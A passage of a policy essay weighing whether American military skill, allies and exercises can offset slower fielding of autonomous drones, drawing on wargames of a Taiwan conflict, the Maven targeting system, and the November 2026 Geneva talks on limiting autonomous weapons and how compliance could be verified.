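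In missile attacks on warships, numbers matter even more than the square law implies when the defence is close to running out of ammunition. Cancian and colleagues assumed that a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile and that each interceptor has a 70% chance of stopping it. Both fail 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). A ship with 90 interceptors could engage 45 missiles, and about four would get through. If 60 arrived, the last 15 would meet no interceptors, and about 19 would get through in total. A third more missiles would give the attacker almost five times as many hits, and a well-trained crew could do little to prevent this.

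### Skill and technology in past wars

The political scientist Stephen Biddle provides the best historical support for relying on skill. In *Military Power*, he argues that neither technology nor numbers can explain who wins land battles without what he calls force employment, the doctrine and tactics with which an army uses its equipment. Since 1917–18, the most successful armies have mastered a "modern system" of cover, concealment, dispersion, suppressive fire and independent movement by small units. This system depends on mission command and good sergeants, because scattered groups of soldiers cannot wait for orders.

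The 1991 Gulf War shows how skill and technology work together. The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, and many observers credited its new weapons. Biddle argued that those weapons were so deadly because Iraqi troops had prepared poor positions and reacted badly. Advanced technology made their mistakes deadlier. This is encouraging for a skilled force, but an American brigade that hid badly from autonomous drones would be similarly vulnerable.

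Biddle (2023) drew a similar conclusion about Ukraine in *Back In the Trenches*, arguing that the tools were sometimes new but the results mostly familiar, because both armies quickly adopted countermeasures. He was writing in August 2023, before fibre-optic drones and terminal guidance became common. Machines now hold much of Ukraine's front line, so he probably underestimated how much would change. But the cycle of countermeasures has continued, so armies that adapt well still benefit.

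His theory is about land warfare on continents. A frigate in the Taiwan Strait has no terrain to use as cover, and dispersion may not protect soldiers if an enemy can afford a drone for each of them. The theory is therefore more relevant to a war in the Baltic states than to the naval part of a war over Taiwan.

Air combat over Vietnam roughly shows how large a skill advantage can be. According to Cancian and colleagues, tests had suggested that two American air-to-air missiles would hit 71% and 65% of the time, but their kill rates in combat were 9% and 15%. In 1969 the Navy opened its Top Gun school to teach selected pilots better combat skills, which they would pass on to others. By the usual figures, Navy pilots shot down about two enemy aircraft for each one they lost before the school opened, and about twelve after air combat resumed in 1972. Better equipment probably contributed to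 the improvement. A sixfold advantage would make up for a delay of about 15 months under the square law, or 31 months under the linear law. But this advantage took about three years to develop, and the American pilots had an enemy to learn from.

The size of the American advantage also depends on the opponent. Since about 2015, Chinese military newspapers have repeated a list of failings called the "five incapables". According to the list, some officers cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, decide on a course of action, deploy troops or deal with the unexpected. Dennis Blasko, a former American military attaché in Beijing, has collected many such phrases and reads them as a sign that senior leaders doubt their own army.

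The PLA has probably had the problem these criticisms describe, but they are poor evidence of how it would fight now. Party leaders use the criticisms to make officers train harder, and the PLA may correct the faults it admits. Cancian and colleagues describe unscripted Chinese air exercises and greater authority for flight leaders, although in early 2023 China still had no equivalent of Top Gun. They also cite a warning by the wargaming expert Christopher Dougherty against lowering estimates of China's ability because Russia performed badly in 2022. Decision-support software could further narrow the gap with American forces.

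### Maven in the campaign against Iran

The American campaign against Iran is the best evidence that a force can decide faster while leaving the decisions to people. Officials quoted in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify the most important targets and help choose weapons. DefenseScoop reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, said people would always make the final decision on what to shoot, while AI could cut work that took hours or days to seconds.

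CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes software that searches satellite pictures and drone video and draws yellow boxes around possible targets. A person checks the label and compares the available aircraft and weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. After ordering the attack, the same person can watch the result. Staff previously had to move this information between eight or nine separate systems. Drew Cukor, the first director of Project Maven, said analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it.

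CSIS describes the more than 1,000 targets of the first day as ten times what had been possible before Maven. That looks generous, since the coalition flew 2,570 attack sorties on one day in 1991. A sortie is not the same as a target, but large air forces could already attack on this scale with enough staff and time to prepare. The roughly hundredfold saving in targeting staff is more impressive. It came from an Army corps's exercises in 2023 and 2024, so it also supports the claim that exercises can prepare a force to use new software before a war.

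After three weeks, the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS estimate that Al-Monitor (2026) cites. The software presumably had not slowed down, so something else probably limited the pace, such as the supply of worthwhile targets or munitions.

The Pentagon and Palantir declined to tell Al-Monitor how well Maven performed, and Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) cautions that the details of its use are unclear. A count of targets does not show how many were the right ones, and the school in Minab was a wrong one. Iran also could not attack American satellites, networks and headquarters on the scale that Chinese strategists plan. It is not known to have had anything like Maven either, so the campaign did not test whether American skill can beat a rival that fielded its technology first.

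### Divided software and the Hedgehog exercise

Testimony by the Army's own civilian leader is evidence against the American claim to excel at joint operations. In May 2026, Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told the Senate Armed Services Committee that Ukraine's Delta system connects every drone, sensor and weapon in a single network. "Ours does not," he said. He blamed a budget process that had for decades rewarded companies for guarding their intellectual property, which left the Army with "walled gardens" of software. Driscoll was asking for looser rules and more budget flexibility, so he had a reason to make the contrast stark, but independent accounts support his main point.

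Bondar and Mande of CSIS find that each service is building its own version of the same idea: Dynamis in the Marine Corps, Overmatch in the Navy, Next Generation Command and Control in the Army, and the Advanced Battle Management System in the Air Force. In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a formal programme and effectively the basis for all this work. Yet Maven was built for intelligence and targeting, not for planning missions or keeping thousands of drones out of each other's way. Each drone maker also supplies control software for its own machines, which adds to the problem.

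The CSIS paper on Maven cites a 2025 Government Accountability Office audit, which found that the Pentagon lacked a framework to guide the whole effort. The auditors also found duplicated work and "limited awareness of experimentation lessons learned". This limited awareness weakens the argument for exercises too, because the services gain little from each other's trials if they don't learn the results.

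The Army responded with Operation Jailbreak, which brought engineers to Fort Carson in Colorado to make all of the Army's equipment send and receive data. By the tenth day, Driscoll estimated that 30 to 50 companies were taking part. Bondar and Mande call it a step in the right direction but only a patch. If it works, it will be a good example of the United States quickly making up for a slow start. Until then, American officers can cooperate through liaison staff and shared procedures, which work well for planning an air campaign but are too slow for directing thousands of drones.

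The most embarrassing evidence comes from Hedgehog, a May 2025 exercise in Estonia with more than 16,000 troops from 12 NATO countries. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in February 2026 that a team of about ten Ukrainians, playing the enemy against forces that included British and Estonian units, mock-destroyed 17 armoured vehicles and carried out 30 other strikes in about half a day. The wider enemy force reportedly put two battalions out of action in a day. According to the newspaper, the Ukrainians used Delta, while NATO soldiers walked about and parked their vehicles without hiding them.

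The Ukrainians won in Hedgehog with drones that people controlled, good command software and three years of experience, so the exercise is not evidence that an autonomy-first force beats a human-centred one. Their success supports Biddle's argument, because the losing side neglected cover and concealment. But it casts serious doubt on the assumption that Western armies already have superior skill, because professional soldiers with good sergeants and regular exercises had failed to learn the most basic lesson of a nearby war.

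The result also needs to be read with some caution. Exercise rules determined which vehicles counted as lost, and the figures come from a newspaper, not a published evaluation. The newspaper did not single out American units, so applying the result to the US Army is an analogy. Soldiers can also learn within weeks to hide their vehicles, without waiting for new technology.

### What the Taiwan wargames assume

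*The First Battle of the Next War*, by Cancian and Heginbotham, describes the most detailed public wargame of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. CSIS set the game in 2026 and ran it 24 times. In most scenarios the United States, Taiwan and Japan defeated the invasion, but with very heavy losses. In three runs with the most likely assumptions, China lost decisively twice and was heading for defeat in the third, while the United States lost an average of 270 combat aircraft, and two aircraft carriers each time. China did not clearly win any of the pessimistic runs (the full report counts 19 in one place and 18 in another), but most of them ended in stalemate. Two optimistic runs ended in decisive Chinese defeats.

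Cancian and colleagues assumed that American, Chinese and Taiwanese forces were equally competent, so these results do not depend on superior American skill. They even assumed that China could land troops and supplies as efficiently as the Americans did late in the Second World War. In one variant, they cut China's landing rate by 30% to match British performance in the Falklands in 1982. If American forces are more skilled, the main results are too pessimistic.

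But the game also shows that some skills might matter little. About 90% of the aircraft that the United States, Japan and Taiwan lost in the main scenario were on the ground when Chinese missiles hit them, so pilot skill hardly mattered. Allies mattered much more, because the United States could not use most of its fighter and attack aircraft without its bases in Japan. Cancian and colleagues expected Australia to help but the Philippines, India, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam to stay out of the fighting.

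Cancian and colleagues set four conditions for a successful defence of Taiwan, and drones are not among them. Taiwan must resist, and the United States must join within days, use its Japanese bases and have enough long-range anti-ship missiles. In every main run of their wargame, the United States used up all of its best anti-ship missiles, about 450, within a week. It also had thousands of JASSM-ER missiles, but nobody outside the military knew whether their seeker could recognise a moving ship. In runs where it could, American aircraft sank the invasion fleet quickly. All the pessimistic runs assumed it could not, and most added other handicaps. The seeker's ability to recognise ships, a modest form of autonomy, therefore mattered more in this game than the pilots' skill.

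CNAS studied drones more directly in *Swarms over the Strait* (2024), using case studies of recent wars and a tabletop exercise in which players talked through their moves. It concluded that China was better placed to use drones over Taiwan because China already had a large and varied fleet. American drones would have to fly much further, which makes them more expensive and therefore scarcer. CNAS recommended fairly simple autonomous drones for attacking ships, but did not expect drones alone to win the war.

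CNAS's earlier games are less useful here because a single play by one group cannot separate the effect of a strength from luck or the players' temperament. In 2022, CNAS worked with the television network NBC to play out a fictional war over Taiwan (CNAS 2022). In April 2023, it ran an exercise on diplomatic, military and economic tools with members of a House committee (Pettyjohn, Wasser and Metrick).

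The Air Force has reached a more enthusiastic conclusion about drones. The War Zone's *Massive Drone Swarm Over Strait Decisive In Taiwan Conflict Wargames* reports that cheap, networked and highly autonomous swarms decided the outcome in several simulations. *Aquatic Tiger*, by Garlauskas, Holliday and colleagues (2026), describes a game in which underwater drones were useful but not decisive, and proved vulnerable in the shallow Taiwan Strait. These were different machines, but the designers of any such game must also decide beforehand how well the drones will communicate, survive and find targets, so a game can show the effects of a working swarm but can't test whether the swarm would work.

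A local ally might matter more than any American drone. *Hellscape for Taiwan* (Pettyjohn and Campbell, 2026) proposes that Taiwan defend itself with layers of drones, mines and artillery. Long-range drones would attack between about 80 and 40 km from the coast, mines and one-way attack drones between 40 and 5 km, and short-range drones over the last 5 km and the beaches. Taiwan can use small, cheap drones because it is already there, while American forces based elsewhere would need longer-range ones. By one estimate the paper cites, China's navy could carry only about 19,000 troops in one trip, so each ship Taiwan sank would matter. But the proposal is a concept, not the result of a wargame, and Taiwan has too few drones and trained operators to carry it out.

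A war could also start with a blockade of Taiwan. Cancian and Heginbotham ran 26 wargames of this scenario for *Lights Out?* and found that a blockade would not be a low-risk option for China, because pressure to escalate could lead to a large-scale war. A long blockade would give American forces more time to adapt than an invasion decided in weeks, but it would also make new drones harder to deliver to Taiwan.

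### Delays of months and delays of years

How much a delay would harm the United States depends partly on what it is late in fielding. Most of the effective drones in Ukraine still attack targets that a person has chosen. If American units had plenty of these, a delay of a year or two in fielding weapons that choose their own targets might do them little harm. If they lacked drones of any kind, or software to coordinate them, skill would have to make up for much more.

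Whether American strengths can make up for slower fielding also depends on how quickly American forces adapt, and their record is mixed. Petraeus and Flanagan note that American forces took until late 1968 to abandon a failing strategy in Vietnam and eight years to develop a workable one in Afghanistan. Yet the Army and Marines wrote a new counterinsurgency manual in ten months in 2006. As the Modern War Institute's *Modern War Journal* (2026) puts it, "Innovation does not equal advantage", and experience does not guarantee advantage either.

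The table gives rough judgements of the delay each strength could offset against a capable rival.

| Strength | Plausible delay it could offset | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mission command and experienced sergeants | Months | By analogy, land battles since 1917 |
| Combat experience | Months, and less as warfare changes | By analogy, the Gulf War; Hedgehog points to its limits |
| Joint operations | Months, if the services connect their software | Direct, but against a weak enemy: Maven in Iran |
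| Demanding exercises | Months, or perhaps one to two years if units train with prototypes | By analogy, Top Gun |
| Allies | Possibly years | Wargames |

Mission command and good sergeants help most at the start of a war, when units must improvise with what they have. The Lanchester table suggests that a rival that keeps adding drones can eventually overcome that advantage. Exercises can make up for a longer delay because they let a unit learn before it has its full equipment. But soldiers gain no skill from a year in which a prototype is waiting for a contract instead of being used in training.

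Allies are the only one of the six strengths that could plausibly offset years of delay in fielding. Japan's bases and Taiwan's coastline will be as close to the fighting in 2030 as they are now, however quickly drones improve, and allied factories can add to the number of weapons. This advantage depends on preparation and on political decisions that no American commander controls. In the CSIS game, the United States lost most of its aircraft at crowded bases without shelters. Cancian and colleagues estimated that 400 more shelters in Japan would cost about $2.4 billion, less than a twentieth of the administration's request for autonomous warfare.

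## Whether the three powers can agree on limits

Fielding autonomous weapons more slowly would put the United States at less of a disadvantage if China and Russia slowed down too, but no agreement obliges any of the three to do so. In November 2026 they agreed only to two more years of drafting, without deciding whether the result will be binding. Russia and the United States oppose binding rules, and nobody has a good way to check whether a rival is following them. Limits are most likely to succeed if each government would want them for its own forces.

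### The Geneva conference of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). This 1980 treaty lets its 128 members add protocols on particular weapons. They decide by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. They adopted their most recent protocol, on unexploded munitions, in 2003.

Before the Review Conference of 16–21 November, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed drafting a binding protocol within a year. Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador due to chair the relevant committee, suggested finishing the talks by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one, JURIST reports.

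Russia resisted most openly. Its delegates argued that the existing law of war already governs these weapons, and their leader reportedly said Moscow had sent no instructions allowing "negotiations" of any kind. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that at about 2:00 on Saturday morning, during the last night, delegates were considering whether to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By 3:30 the text used "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions.

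Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (Reuters, in The Straits Times, 2026) also describes Russia repeatedly objecting and proposing minor amendments on the final day.

The United States wanted voluntary norms. *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), Bot Mutiny's summary of a *Guardian* report, cites diplomats who said that American delegates, unlike the Russians, had looked for wording everyone could accept. Even so, either the United States or Russia could have blocked a binding mandate alone.

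The same summary lists China among the states that supported or were willing to accept a new protocol. This position commits China to little as long as its definition of unacceptable weapons covers only those no competent army would want. In the expert talks before the conference, China also joined Israel, Russia and the United States in insisting that the agreement cover only "lethal" autonomous weapons, SIPRI reports. Most states wanted to delete the word. If it stays, a government could argue that the rules don't cover a munition built to destroy radars, even though it might kill the radar's crew.

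The members finally told their expert group to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. The group will recommend either a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and any member can veto the choice. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, quotes campaigners who called this a "watered-down mandate", while the Swiss hosts called it a significant step forward. It is a small step forward, because the group must now write the instrument itself rather than agree on its elements, but the three powers have not accepted a limit on any weapon.

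### UN votes and the REAIM summits

The opponents are isolated in the UN General Assembly. In November 2025, 156 countries voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons. The United States, Russia and Israel voted against it and China abstained, according to Vision of Humanity. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries supported a resolution that called on the CCW to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia and Israel were again among the opponents, as were Belarus and North Korea. Three weeks later in Geneva, that majority could not get the word "negotiate" into the text.

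Voluntary declarations have also lost support among the major powers. The Netherlands started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which cover all military AI. China endorsed the first summit's declaration in 2023 but not the second's in 2024, which the United States and more than 60 other countries signed. Hiebert reports in *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* that only 35 of 85 countries signed at the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, and that neither the United States nor China was among them. The organisers had not invited Russia after its invasion of Ukraine, according to Just Security.

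The signatories in Spain agreed that people should remain responsible for military AI from design to use. The promise is not binding, so the refusal to make it is discouraging. But the refusal is weak evidence about how American forces behave, because Directive 3000.09 already imposes stricter requirements than the declaration would have.

### What Washington and Beijing have told each other

The clearest understanding between the United States and China concerns nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use them. This political statement included no means of checking compliance, and Russia was not part of it. It also does not rule out software that warns of an attack or recommends a response. In June 2026, President Trump cancelled American guidance containing a similar rule, so it is unclear how much weight his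 administration gives the statement.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in the same week as the Geneva conference. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (Voice of America, November 2026) reported that no written statement released after the talks contained this agreement. In its account, China said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, December 2026).

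Both phrases could describe almost any weapon. A person is "involved" when approving each attack, but also when launching a Harpy that will hunt radars on its own. An American general could say that the limits set before launch keep the Harpy under human control, while a Chinese official could say that a weapon is under control only if someone can suspend it. The leaders may have agreed on the words because they did not have to settle this disagreement. Bot Mutiny's summary adds that American delegates in Geneva mentioned the leaders' discussion but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

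### Why compliance is hard to check

Inspectors can count missile silos and bombers. The last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, New START, allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could in principle count drones too, but they could not tell from a count which ones need a person's approval to attack.

Suppose a drone's software finds a vehicle, sends the operator a picture and waits for a "yes" before attacking. A programmer could delete the waiting step, or make the drone treat two seconds of silence as a "yes". The drone would then attack without human approval, but its hardware would be unchanged. Its owner could install the new software on thousands of drones in hours.

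Inspectors could examine the software itself. If 1% of a very large fleet had the forbidden version, checking 300 drones chosen at random would give them a 95% chance of finding at least one. But the result would be out of date after the next update. A government could also keep the forbidden version on a server and install it only when war began, so inspectors would find nothing in peacetime.

Armed forces also have good reason to keep their code secret, since an enemy who knows how a drone recognises a tank can design a decoy to fool it. Inspectors could check the code without reading it by comparing its digital fingerprint, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the code, with the approved one. But a dishonest owner could rig the drone's computer to report the approved fingerprint while running different code.

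Hardware offers a little more evidence, as with the V2U wrecks found without modems. States could agree to fit every armed drone with a receiver for a stop command, and anyone who recovered a wreck could check for one. But a receiver would not show that a person had been monitoring the drone or that the link had survived jamming.

### Narrower limits

Robin Geiss, who directs the UN's disarmament research institute, considers a global convention on military AI unrealistic for now. He would like Washington and Beijing to discuss a moratorium on crossing critical technical thresholds, which scientists would define (Yang, 2026, *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall*). A moratorium would be quicker to negotiate than a global treaty, but its usefulness would depend on how well violations could be detected. The table considers detection for more modest proposals.

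| Limit | What a rival could check | What it could not check |
|---|---|---|
| Incident channel | Whether anyone answers, and whether the explanation fits its own radar records | Whether a person or a machine made the mistake |
| Rules for encounters at sea or in the air | Distance, speed and aggressive manoeuvres | How the software would respond to an attack |
| Ban on AI launching nuclear weapons | Very little | Almost everything that matters |
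| Shared test standards | Results of trials it is allowed to watch | Whether the fielded version is the one tested |
| Logs of each attack | Who approved it, if the owner hands over an intact log | Attacks whose logs are lost, withheld or forged |

An incident channel is the easiest measure to set up because neither side has to give up any weapons. *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (Axios, September 2026) reports that the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents after a summit that month. If two drone patrols began shooting at each other, officers could use such a channel to say that nobody had ordered an attack, but only if the other side answered. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

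Rules for encounters would do more, because each side can observe whether the other follows them. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that their warships would keep clear of one another and not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers. A modern version could require armed uncrewed vessels to stay a set distance from another country's ships. A captain could measure that distance without knowing anything about the vessel's software. The rule would also address one of the most dangerous cases, in which the first serious error on a patrol starts a war.

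Bans on particular weapons have sometimes worked. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) cites the CCW protocol that prohibited blinding lasers before their use became widespread. All three powers have since joined it. But few armies needed a weapon designed to blind people, and its victims would have distinctive injuries. Armies want autonomous weapons much more, and the damage from a strike does not show whether a person chose the target.

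A ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons has the advantage that few leaders want to hand over that decision. The ban may be less secure than it looks, because a government that fears losing its leaders in a surprise attack has a reason to automate retaliation. The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter for this purpose in the 1980s, although in most accounts a small crew makes the final decision.

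Test standards and logs would deal most directly with unreliable weapons. A useful log would record what the sensors detected, which software version was running, and who approved the attack and when. Each entry could include a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that investigators could detect later changes to the record. However, a munition that has lost its communications link cannot transmit its log before it explodes, so the records would be least complete for the most autonomous weapons.

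After Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes to the expert group's report in September, the final version no longer mentioned predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). Yet Trump's June memorandum and the Senate committee's draft defence bill contain similar requirements. This suggests that the United States objects mainly to international obligations and might accept many of the same requirements as domestic policy. It could then publish its test standards without waiting for a treaty.

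### Whether limits would bind only those who obey them

Critics of arms control argue that careful states would keep their promises while others cheated. The history of landmines gives this argument some support. Most countries joined the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but Russia, China and the United States did not. After Russia used mines on a large scale in Ukraine, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided that they could no longer safely observe the ban and withdrew from the treaty.

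A treaty on autonomous weapons could follow the same course. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the treaties banning cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, told the *Guardian* that governments can negotiate one within 15 months. If it were negotiated outside the CCW, Russia and the United States could not veto it, but they also would not have to join. The treaty would therefore do little to slow the competition between the three powers, though it might still discourage other countries from buying or making these weapons.

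The objection is much weaker against limits that help a government control its own forces. A president who orders a ceasefire needs drones that stop attacking, whether or not the enemy's drones do. The Chinese Communist Party wants to know which officer approved a strike, and a log would record that. Both could benefit from such measures without trusting a rival.

This reply works only for limits that a government would have reason to adopt anyway. An agreement can still help, because in theory mutual restraint can be stable once each side is confident enough that the other will also hold back. Published standards and observable rules at sea could build some of that confidence.

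Observing other limits puts an army at a military disadvantage. An army would probably keep its stop commands and logs even after an enemy abandoned its own. But if it had promised never to let a drone choose a target after losing the link to its operator, it might break that promise in the first week of heavy jamming.
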